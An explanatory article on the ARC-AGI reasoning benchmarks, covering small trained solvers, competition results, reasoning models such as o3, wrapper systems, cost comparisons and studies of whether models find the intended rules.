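CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, starts with 76,000 random weights and trains on a single puzzle, with no other data. It is also based on compression. Suppose someone has to describe the outputs of the largest-shape puzzle, in as few symbols as possible, to a friend who already has the input grids. They could list the positions of all 15 red cells in the three outputs. Saying which shape turns red in each grid would be shorter, and a single rule for all the grids might be shorter still. CompressARC uses gradient descent to find a compact description of the grids it is given, and its answer is the test output that this description implies.

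*ARC Prize 2025* reports that CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but they are striking because CompressARC learned nothing from other puzzles. Its only prior knowledge is in the design of its network, which its developers chose to suit coloured grids.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million weights. It keeps a current answer and a scratchpad of numbers. At each of up to 16 steps, it updates the scratchpad several times, using the question and the current answer, and then uses the scratchpad to revise the answer. On the largest-shape puzzle, an early draft might color the wrong shape red, and a later step could correct it. A network that writes one cell after another cannot go back and correct a cell in this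 way. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize groups TRM with CompressARC as "zero-pretraining" methods, which is a little misleading. TRM starts from random weights, but it trains on the ARC collection rather than on one puzzle.

mdlARC also trains on many puzzles at once. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small transformer that starts from scratch and learns to predict grid pairs written out as sequences. Its training data are the public training puzzles together with the examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not the test answers. Each puzzle has its own short list of adjustable numbers. If the largest-shape puzzle were in the set, the main network could learn about shapes from all the other puzzles, while the puzzle's own numbers recorded what was particular to it. The whole run took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Besides the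 44% on ARC-AGI-1, the model scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. For 400 evaluation puzzles, 67 cents works out at less than a fifth of a cent each.

| System | Learns from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | The ARC collection | 45% | 8% |
| mdlARC | The ARC collection | 44% | 7% |

The two systems that learn from a whole collection of puzzles solve more than twice as many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as CompressARC and up to twice as many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so experience with other puzzles matters even when the network is tiny. Neither was trained on text from the internet, which makes it hard to argue that solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles requires a large language model's general knowledge.

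ARC-AGI-2 remained much harder for these systems until 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), on a small technology news site, briefly reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on that year's public leaderboard. If this is accurate, a network about a fiftieth the size of NVARC's main model beat NVARC's winning score from the year before.

### From 24% to 91.25%

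In the 2026 competition, a submitted system had twelve hours on four mid-range graphics processors, with no internet access, to solve 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes per task. CompressARC takes 20 minutes per task on one processor, so it would need 80 hours of processor time for all 240, but the competition allowed 48.

NVARC, a team at the chip company NVIDIA, won in 2025 by doing the heavy computation in advance. According to NVIDIA, long chains of reasoning could not fit into the time allowed, so the team used them beforehand to produce synthetic puzzles. NVARC's published material lists 103,000 of these, which the team expanded to 3.2 million by transforming them. The team trained a language model with four billion weights on these puzzles, adapted it to each hidden puzzle with the ARChitects' method, and combined it with TRM. The combined system scored 24.03% on the private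 ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. They had replaced their earlier model with one that starts from a fully masked grid and can fill in and revise cells in any order, so it doesn't have to commit to the top-left cell first. MindsAI came third with 12.64%.

ARC Prize concluded at the end of 2025 that reaching its 85% target was mainly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap would still take new ideas. Faisal reports that a year later four teams passed 85% on the private tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. All the winning solutions are open source.

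Nguyen and Trinh describe part of that rise in detail. They tested open models under the 2026 limits and ran 189 trials on the 120 semi-private tasks.

| Open model | Starting score | Final score | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC's grid model, 4 billion weights | 28.96% | 33.06% | More training on real ARC tasks, better use of the four processors |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 27 billion weights | 26.81% | 44.03% | Better use of the time limit, programs as second answers |
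| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion weights | | 56.67% | Smaller memory needs, a tool for checking programs |

The two Qwen models are reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. By 2026, open models of this kind could run within the competition's limits. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that the 27-billion-weight model could write about 62,000 tokens per test input. That was enough for one long attempt at each input but not two, so they started the first attempt on every input before making any second one. They also had the model write a Python program after each answer, and checked the program on the examples. A program that passed gave them a second answer that was usually right, with little extra computation.

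Given the largest-shape puzzle, such a system might work out the "largest" grid and then write the program for it. The second attempt would help if the model had made a mistake while writing out the grid, but would add nothing if both attempts agreed.

Most of the gain from 26.81% to 44.03% came from this procedure, not from extra training. The unmodified model had scored 42.36% when ARC Prize tested it with no time limit, so Nguyen and Trinh had mostly recovered the points lost to the time limit.

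The largest model runs fast because it is divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only six billion of its 125 billion weights for any one token. But all the weights have to fit in memory, which left little room to work on several puzzles at once. Nguyen and Trinh cut the number of experts in each layer from 512 to 296, keeping the ones most useful for ARC puzzles and for writing programs. Together with some other savings, this let the model hold 1.96 million tokens of work in progress instead of 0.55 million.

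No version of the grid model trained on nearly 96,000 synthetic puzzles, built from 12,000 different rules, beat the one trained on real tasks. One possible reason is that the synthetic puzzles didn't look much like the real ones. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.

Their best score is still about 35 points below Chen's, far more than the difference between the semi-private and private tasks could explain. Faster processing, better use of memory and program checks account for much of the rise from 24% to 57%. The winners must have had a further advantage, either in how they trained their models or in how they used them on each puzzle. ARC Prize's view is that the remaining problem was engineering. Four teams passed 85% in the same year, which fits that view better than a breakthrough by a single team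 would have.

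## What changed when language models began to reason before answering?

GPT-4o started answering an ARC puzzle almost at once, whereas the o1 models, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2024, first wrote out a long chain of intermediate steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes them as "specially trained to emulate reasoning", with extra time to refine this text before answering. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that the best of them scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. The o1 models' weights, like GPT-4o's, stayed fixed at test time.

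### Training a reasoning model

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model that has learned to predict text. Its developers then train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as sums or programming exercises with tests. In a simple version, one round goes like this:

1. The model writes several chains of reasoning for the same problem. It picks each token partly at random, so the chains differ.
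2. A checking program gives each chain a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A training step makes the chains that did better than average more probable, and the others less probable.

For a single weight *w* and a single chain, the step is

new *w* = old *w* + *η* × (reward − average reward) × (slope of log P(chain) at the old *w*)

where P(chain) is the probability the model gave to that whole text. If two of eight chains are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right chain then counts with a factor of +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25.

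The reward depends only on the final answer, but the model can learn to check its work without anyone teaching it to. If each guess is right 30% of the time, a chain of reasoning that reliably tests its first guess, and makes a second if the first fails, is right 51% of the time. Chains that include a check therefore earn the reward more often, so training makes checking more common.

OpenAI has not published the details of how it trained o1 or o3, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for a similar model, R1, in January 2025. One version, R1-Zero, learned through reinforcement learning alone to write long chains of reasoning that went back over earlier steps, with no human-written examples to copy.

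### Searching for a rule in text

A transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it writes, so a model that answers immediately has only one pass through its layers before it commits to the first cell of the grid. Writing out its reasoning first gives the model another pass for every token, and it can store interim results in the text because it can read what it has already written.

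On the largest-shape puzzle, a chain might start with the rule "turn every shape of five or more cells red", show that it fails on the third example, and move on to "turn the largest shape red", which fits all three. This is a program search with rules written in English instead of code. The trained weights generate the candidate rules, so the search can begin with plausible ones instead of listing every short rule.

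If each proposed rule had an independent 10% chance of being right, twenty proposals would include a right one 88% of the time. But the model also has to recognise which rule is right. A program search runs each rule on the examples, whereas a model that checks in text has to work out what the rule would produce, and it can make mistakes. If its check passes every right rule and 5% of the wrong ones, the first rule to pass will be right only 69% of the time.

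The chains of real models contain this kind of checking. ARC Prize (2025) quotes a chain in which Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its solution may break a constraint of the puzzle and goes back to the arrangement of boxes. Longer chains leave more room for such checks, but models often write far more than a puzzle needs. On one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a heavier reasoning mode, used 138,000.

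### o3 in December 2024

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's next reasoning model, now known as o3-preview, at two levels of computation that OpenAI had specified. The tokens, times and costs in this table are for the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
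| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Semi-private score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation score | 82.8% | 91.5% |

Both columns work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra money paid for more attempts of about the same length. On 100 semi-private puzzles, the additional attempts produced about twelve more correct answers for roughly $453,000, or $38,000 each. Even then, o3-preview failed on about 9% of the public puzzles, which ARC Prize describes as straightforward for people.

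OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, which would be 300 of them. Anyone may train on these, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so the result can't show how much of the score depended on practice with the format.

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different from the one ARC Prize had tested earlier. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI had not trained this version directly on ARC puzzles, and had also tuned it for chat, added the ability to read images and allowed it less computation. Because all of this changed together, the drop from the earlier model's 76% to 53% doesn't show the effect of the ARC training either.

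At its high setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but this overstates its accuracy on the full set, because the puzzles it finished first tended to be easier. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard.

### What was o3 doing?

Chollet, writing for ARC Prize when the results came out, argued that o3 was a real break from earlier language models. He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from text. A prompt retrieves one, which the model applies. This fails when no stored program fits the task. In his view, o3 could combine stored pieces into a new program, written as reasoning steps in English.

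He guessed that o3 did this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged which were promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which explores possible moves as a branching tree. He acknowledged that this was speculation.

Chollet also had two reservations. Nobody can run an English program on the examples to see whether it works, so a model has to judge it, and may judge wrongly on unfamiliar tasks. And o3 depended on reasoning that people had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself.

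Other researchers thought the explanation was simpler. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on the day of the announcement that o1 was just a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also thought that a single model generating text in the usual way could account for the results. He still considered them important, and his article *OpenAI's o3* (2024) describes the ARC result as "effectively solving" the challenge.

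Some of this disagreement is about what "search" means. A model that tries the rule "five or more cells" in its chain of thought, rejects it and moves on to "largest" is searching through rules without a second model. The factual questions are whether o3 had an extra mechanism that explored and discarded branches, and whether it was a new kind of system.

Several observations supported Chollet at the time. Years of building larger models had barely raised ARC scores, and o3 was unlikely to be orders of magnitude larger than its predecessors, as Kowatek notes. ARC Prize found that typical systems that write a single chain of thought levelled off at about 30% on ARC-AGI-1. It could not easily explain why the released o3 scored nearly double that, and it called its guesses speculative.

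The token counts fit the simpler account better. With six attempts of 56,000 tokens each per puzzle, o3 scored 76%, and six attempts are too few for much of a tree search. A vote among 1,024 attempts of the same length could plausibly explain the rest. Interconnects mentions that OpenAI used such a vote for o3's score on programming contests, but ARC Prize's write-up doesn't specify how OpenAI turned the attempts on each puzzle into final answers.

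The best evidence came later, from models anyone can download and run. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the open reasoning models that Nguyen and Trinh adapted, writes one token at a time with no search outside the model. Before they adapted it, the model scored 42.36% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, compared with 2.9% for the released o3. This doesn't prove how OpenAI's system worked in 2024, but it shows that such scores don't require a separate search. R1-Zero also weakens Chollet's second reservation, because it learned to reason without human-written chains of thought.

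So Chollet was probably wrong about how o3 worked. He also wrote that its improvement proved that "architecture is everything", which doesn't hold up if he meant the design of the network. His broader point holds up better, because training models to reason produced gains that years of making them larger had not.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with finding rules. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas duplicated every row and column of a puzzle that o1-mini could solve. The rule was essentially the same, but o1-mini consistently failed on the enlarged version. Anokas argues that larger grids make a model combine numbers further apart in the text, which is harder for models smaller than o3. If so, o3 may have beaten earlier models partly by reading and writing large grids more accurately.

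### From 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet predicted in December 2024 that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with heavy computation. The released o3 scored far lower, though it used much less computation than o3-preview had. When ARC Prize tested reasoning systems from every major laboratory in June 2025, it reported "complete failure on ARC-AGI-2".

Scores then rose quickly. The table below shows verified semi-private results for commercial models without added software. The GPT-5.2 and Deep Think preview figures are from the leaderboard of 3 February 2026, as reproduced in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). The later Deep Think result is from Vahdati and colleagues.

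| Period | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |

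OpenAI's GPT-5.6 passed 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, at a cost per task that Alberto calls negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and three Gemini 4 models all scored 98.5%, so that test can no longer separate the leading models.

This wasn't true of every new model. Reflection's Beam 1.0 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, both listed in October 2026, scored 23.5% and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. So reasoning before answering isn't enough by itself, and what a model learned in training still matters. ARC Prize suspects that ARC-like material in the training data explains some of the rise in scores.

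### Software around the model

Two independent developers got better results from the commercial models of late 2025 by writing software that called them repeatedly, without changing the models' weights.

Poetiq, a startup, built a refinement loop around commercial models. The system checks its own progress and stops when it rates the solution good enough, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Using Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the verified ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31. That 38-fold increase works out to about $130 for each additional puzzle solved. TechTalks also reports that the system makes fewer than two requests per puzzle on average, so each request probably triggers a great deal of reasoning to reach that cost.

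The loop beat the Deep Think preview by nine points at less than half the cost. Weeks later, GPT-5.2 came within about a point of the loop's score without using a loop, for $1.90 per task. Poetiq then put GPT-5.2 inside its system and reported 75% on the public puzzles at under $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That score isn't directly comparable with the verified scores.

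Johan Land, an independent researcher, relied on variety instead of repeated improvement. His system makes up to 29 separate attempts at each test input, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5:

- Eight attempts read the grids as rows of numbers.
- Ten read a picture of them. Land made the pictures slightly distorted, because exact ones worked worse, possibly because the models went back to reading them cell by cell.
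- Eleven write a program, and most of these can run it and correct it.

If the first eight attempts, a mix of text and code, largely agree, the system skips the rest. It did so for 37 of the 167 test inputs in the public evaluation set and got 36 of them right.

Different representations suit different rules. In one puzzle, the rule is like holding a magnifying glass over a small part of the grid. Seven of the ten picture attempts solved it, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the programs. In another, the solver has to trace the edge of a shape, and only the programs succeeded.

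Land then uses three copies of GPT-5.2 as judges. Each reads all the attempts, including their reasoning, and picks two answers. A judge's first choice gets two points and its second gets one, and the system submits the two grids with the most points. A judge can also assemble a new answer from parts of failed attempts. Land measured how much the parts of this system added on the public puzzles. The first three rows cover only the 130 test inputs for which all 29 attempts ran.

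| Part of the system | Test inputs that only this part got right |
|---|---|
| Text attempts | 2 |
| Picture attempts | 6 |
| Program attempts | 7 |
| Judges, compared with a simple vote | 7 |
| New answers written by judges | 1 |

The full system solved 128 of the 167 test inputs. A simple vote without the judges would have solved 120, or 72%. Most of the score therefore came from strong models making many varied attempts, and the judges added about five percentage points.

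The judges helped most when the majority was wrong. In one puzzle, twelve attempts produced the same wrong grid, eight produced another, and only one was right. The judges found that the attempts had one rule in common, copying a stamp across the grid, but that the examples didn't make clear what happens when a stamp runs over the border. They submitted one answer for each possibility, and one was correct.

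The judges did worse when a test input introduced something new. In one puzzle, the examples show water flowing down, and one of the test inputs also has walls that block it. Most attempts ignored the walls, and the judges sided with those attempts. In all, the system missed 17 test inputs for which at least one attempt had the right answer.

On the semi-private puzzles, Land's system scored 72.9%, the highest verified score when ARC Prize announced it in February 2026. It also scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles Land had not used while designing it. He found that asking models to refine their answers over several rounds made the attempts more alike and lowered the score, whereas refinement had worked for Poetiq. Both results may hold, because refinement can repair a nearly correct rule but can also keep a model working from a wrong first idea. This explanation is a guess, since neither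 developer tested the other's method in the same system.

Gemini 3 Deep Think overtook Land's system the same month, scoring 84.6% at about a third of the cost. Land had expected something like this, arguing that better models would narrow the gap between a fixed wrapper and the best single model inside it.

### What does the cost per task measure?

ARC Prize plots scores against cost because enough computation can raise a score. It notes on its *Leaderboard* that scores typically level off as a model gets more time to reason. GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% at $1.39 per task and 52.9% at a higher setting that cost $1.90. The Pro version cost eight times as much as the higher setting and scored 1.3 points more, a difference of one or two puzzles.

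Vahdati and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of 390 in one year, from o3-preview's high setting to GPT-5.2 Pro. They attribute most of the drop to running fewer attempts in parallel.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, high compute, December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3-preview, low compute, December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
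| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |

Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 2,400 times less than the high setting of o3-preview, but only 14 times less than the low setting. The smaller figure is the better guide to how much cheaper reasoning became, because the high setting cost far more than the low one and scored only twelve points higher. Even so, a fourteenfold fall in cost in fourteen months is very fast, especially as Opus 4.6 also scored 17 points higher than the low setting.

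Cost in dollars also depends on factors unrelated to the solver, such as the token price used in the calculation. ARC Prize first priced o3-preview's low-compute run on the 400 public puzzles at $6,677, or $17 each. It later priced the same output at the rate for a different OpenAI model, which raised the cost to $66,772, or $167 each. At $80 per million tokens, the rate it has since applied to the semi-private run, the public run would cost $22 per puzzle.

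Land's system cost $19.69 per task on the public puzzles and $38.99 on the semi-private ones. He attributes the difference mainly to unreliable servers. In the public run, 84% of his requests to GPT-5.2 failed, and he suspects the semi-private run was at least as bad.

Comparing models' costs with people's is also difficult, because a model can look cheaper or more expensive depending on which human cost is used. ARC Prize lists the human panel at $17 per ARC-AGI-2 task, about nine times what GPT-5.2 cost at its highest setting. But this figure reflects what ARC Prize pays people, and Chollet points out that the energy a person uses on a puzzle costs only cents. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human mental effort.

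None of these prices measures learning efficiency in Chollet's sense. His formula has terms for prior knowledge and experience but none for computation at test time. It would not penalize o3-preview for making 1,024 attempts instead of six, because the model received the same examples either way. It would count the knowledge the model gained in training, which the cost per task leaves out. ARC Prize describes the limit for offline competition entries as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each. That figure also leaves out the training that developers did beforehand.

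## Does a high score show that the model found the right rule?

ARC's scoring checks only whether the output grid is correct, so a solver can pass a puzzle with the wrong rule. In the largest-shape puzzle, "turn the leftmost shape red" fails only because the largest shape in the test grid isn't the leftmost. If the positions were random, the largest shape would be leftmost in about a third of test grids with three shapes, and a solver using the wrong rule would get those right.

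More test grids would catch more of these shortcuts. The "leftmost" rule would pass three random test grids only about one time in 27. But most ARC tasks have a single test grid, and extra grids don't help if the puzzle's inventor always happens to put the large shape on the left.

A grid written as numbers also allows shortcuts that someone looking at a coloured picture can't see. Suppose the three shapes had different colours, and the largest happened to have the highest colour number in every example. "Recolour the shape with the highest number" would then fit the examples, even though the numbers are arbitrary labels.

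### Sixteen concepts

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, built a set of easier puzzles to check whether a solver that handles a concept once can handle it again in a different form. They made ten tasks by hand for each of 16 concepts, such as "copy" or "inside and outside", with three test grids per task. For sameness, one task requires the solver to keep only the objects with the same shape, another to keep only the lines that run in the same direction, and another to compare the two halves of a grid.

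The 415 people tested had three attempts at each test grid. Averaged over the concepts, they got 91% of the grids right. Wind's program search, which had won the 2020 competition, got 51%, the runner-up got 28% and GPT-4 got 19%. Wind's program scored 77% on extending lines to a boundary but only 23% on copying, while people scored 93% and 94%. Its 142 hand-written operations presumably suited some concepts much better than others.

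People and the program also made different mistakes. In one copying task, a person put the copy in the right place but deleted the original. The program's answer to the same grid showed no sign of copying.

The human average slightly overstates how well people did, because Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of their 482 original participants, mostly for giving empty or nonsensical explanations. They also found that a few of their tasks had more than one reasonable answer, and that a solver could pass a few others by returning the test input unchanged.

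### Asking for the rule

Two years later, reasoning models scored close to people on these puzzles, so Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute asked models to state their rule as well as produce the grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 one attempt at each of the 480 ConceptARC test grids. The human answers and explanations came from the 2023 study.

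The researchers then sorted the rules by hand as intended, unintended or wrong. Intended rules use the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended rules fit the examples in some other way, and wrong rules don't fit the examples. When four of the researchers independently sorted the same 192 rules, any two agreed on about 85% of them.

Some unintended rules were ingenious. In one task, several shapes overlap and the solver has to find the one at the bottom of the stack. Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses it. This works for the examples and all three test grids because shapes lower in the stack are partly covered, but it would fail if a shape higher up were a thin cross. Other unintended rules depended on the numbers used to represent colours. In a task about what lies above what, o3 looked for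 the highest number in the grid, because in both examples the odd colour out happened to have a higher number than the main one.

This table covers the runs in which models received the grids as text and could run Python code. The last four columns break down only the correct answers.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
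| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% of people's. But nearly a fifth of the human explanations were too unclear to sort. Without those, people used the intended rule 91% of the time. If all the unclear explanations came from shortcuts, people would be no better than o3. That seems unlikely, though nobody can check it. People also saw pictures, so they couldn't have used the colour numbers. Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested people on the text version.

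The gap between o3 and Claude mostly disappears if we count the intended rules they found instead of their correct grids. Claude often stated the intended rule and then produced a wrong grid, which o3 rarely did. If we add those cases to the correct answers, both models found the intended rule for about 57% of the test grids, although o3's score was 21 points higher. Some of Claude's grids were wrong only in their format, such as having rows separated by commas.

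In the same figures, o3's grid was correct about 55% of the time when the model stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples, which gives a rough idea of how often a shortcut produces the right answer.

All of this assumes that a model's stated rule is the one it used. The stated rule matched the model's own output grid in more than 90% of cases, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it. If the largest shape is also the leftmost, a model that chose the shape for being leftmost but wrote "largest" would still pass this check.

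The models' rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran the models three times on 48 of the test grids, without Python, each model's overall results hardly changed, but its rule fell into the same category all three times for only a little over half the grids. Across its runs on text, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the 480 grids, so it could find the right abstraction much more often than a single run suggests.

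### Misreading the grid

When the models received pictures instead, none of the three got more than 7% of the grids right without Python. With Python, o3 reached 29% because it could use image-processing software to measure the picture, while the other two stayed below 7%. Extra reasoning alone made no difference to o3's score.

| Model, with pictures and Python | Correct grids | Intended rule stated |
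|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7% | 14% |

Here the score understates what the models worked out. Gemini stated the intended rule about four times as often as it produced the right grid. Beger and colleagues found visual mistakes, such as the wrong grid size or an object slightly out of place, in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Misreading an example can also stop a model from finding the rule, which is probably one reason o3 found fewer intended rules from pictures than from text.

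Difficulty reading and writing grids probably causes some failures on text as well. Compared with people, the models did best on counting tasks, where the answer is often a single row or column. Gemini got 87% of these right and people got 61%. The models did worst on tasks that ask for a cleaned-up copy of a large, noisy picture, where people got 89% and o3 got 47%. Copying a large grid number by number gives a model many chances to make a mistake.

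But the clean-up tasks also had one of the highest shares of unintended rules. In one task, o3 recoloured each cell to match most of its neighbours, without identifying the object under the noise. So errors in reading and writing can't explain all the failures.

### Using a rule in five ways

Stated rules need human judges, and a model can state a rule without being able to use it. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues tested whether a model could reuse the rule it had inferred, in five ways that software can mark. On the largest-shape puzzle, the tests would look like this:

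- Definition. The model writes a program for the rule, which must work on about 300 further grids. "Leftmost" would almost certainly fail.
- Classification. The model decides which of five new pairs follow the rule, and must get all five right. In one pair, a small shape might have turned red.
- Generation. The model invents a new pair. A model that believed in "leftmost" would pass if it happened to draw the largest shape on the left.
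- Editing. The model repairs a corrupted pair without changing too much of it.
- Inversion. The model gets an output grid and has to find an input that would produce it. Here it could simply turn the red shape grey again, with no idea of "largest".

The researchers ran five models twice on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and on P-ARC, a set of 50 puzzles they wrote themselves. Each test took place in a new conversation. "All five" means that a model passed every test for a puzzle in the same run.

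| Model | Public: grid | Public: program | Public: all five | New: grid | New: program | New: all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 79% | 58% | 45% | 12% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 67% | 38% | 64% | 25% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 74% | 47% | 31% | 14% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 57% | 21% | 24% | 6% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 65% | 39% | 17% | 10% | 2% |

Some differences between the models don't show up in the ordinary ARC score. Gemini and Claude score almost the same on output grids, but their rates of passing all five tests differ by 20 points. Kimi has the lowest ordinary score on the public puzzles, yet passes all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax.

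The large drop from the ordinary score to "all five" is harder to interpret. A model that passes each of five tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time if the results were independent. The models did better than they would have if the results were independent, because a puzzle that is easy in one test tends to be easy in the others, but much of the drop still comes from requiring five passes instead of one.

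The researchers tried to separate wrong rules from unreliability by retesting GPT-5.4 ten times on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while the same test repeated five times did so in 20.2%. Without the generation test, the figures were nearly the same, at 15.0% and 14.4%. Results also varied between runs: GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 public puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 in both. Much of what the five tests reveal therefore seems to be unreliability, which checking a single output grid also misses.

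The program column is the most direct evidence about rules, because a program that works on hundreds of grids must contain something close to the right rule. On the public puzzles, GPT-5.4's programs passed 11 points less often than its grids, and Claude's passed 21 points less often. About 84% of the failed programs on these puzzles ran but gave at least one wrong grid. This is good evidence that the models produced some correct grids without finding the full rule. It isn't proof in every case, since some rules are easy to see but hard to write as code.

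Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict a rule they have written down correctly. Models whose programs passed the examples and the original test still failed to produce a valid new pair 16% of the time, and failed at inversion 10% of the time. These rates are more useful than the reported agreement between programs and answers. On the public puzzles, the two agreed only 21% of the time when the program was right and the answer in another test was wrong, but low agreement is almost guaranteed in those cases because a wrong answer has to disagree with a correct program. The models never saw their own programs during the other tests, so some may have inferred a different rule the second time.

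Human mistakes were the hardest for models to spot. On the new puzzles, the models accepted 47% to 71% of the wrong grids made by people, but at most 23% of those from a deliberately damaged program. A person's wrong answer often follows a rule close to the right one.

Nobody has measured how often people would pass all five tests. The only human check on the new puzzles was that at least one research team member, other than the puzzle's author, had solved each one. Most of the models also ran at a low reasoning setting, which affects scores. Claude passed all five tests on 38% of the public puzzles when it could reason first and on 22% when it couldn't.

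### Learning the style of the test

Hiding the test puzzles prevents a model from memorising their answers, but the model can still become familiar with ARC puzzles in general. *ARC Prize 2025* gives an example from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the correct ARC colours. It must have learned this from ARC material in its training data.

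Knowing the colour names doesn't solve a puzzle, so the example shows that the model was exposed to ARC data but not how much this helped. ARC Prize believes that such exposure helps, but admits that it doesn't know by how much, or whether developers exposed their models on purpose. Ordinary overfitting leads to a low score on hidden tasks, but this kind may not, because the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones and a model that has learned what ARC puzzles are usually like will do well on both.

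To estimate part of the effect, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the grids with symbols such as "?" and "@", left the puzzles otherwise unchanged, and gave them to GPT-5.2.

| Public evaluation puzzles | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77% and 81% | 63% and 67% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23% and 23% | 17% and 13% |

The paper concludes that the model had overfitted to the digits. But the model kept most of its ability on ARC-AGI-1 when punctuation replaced them, and part of the loss may have another cause. Rows of punctuation may be harder for a language model to read than rows of digits, even if it has never seen an ARC puzzle. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

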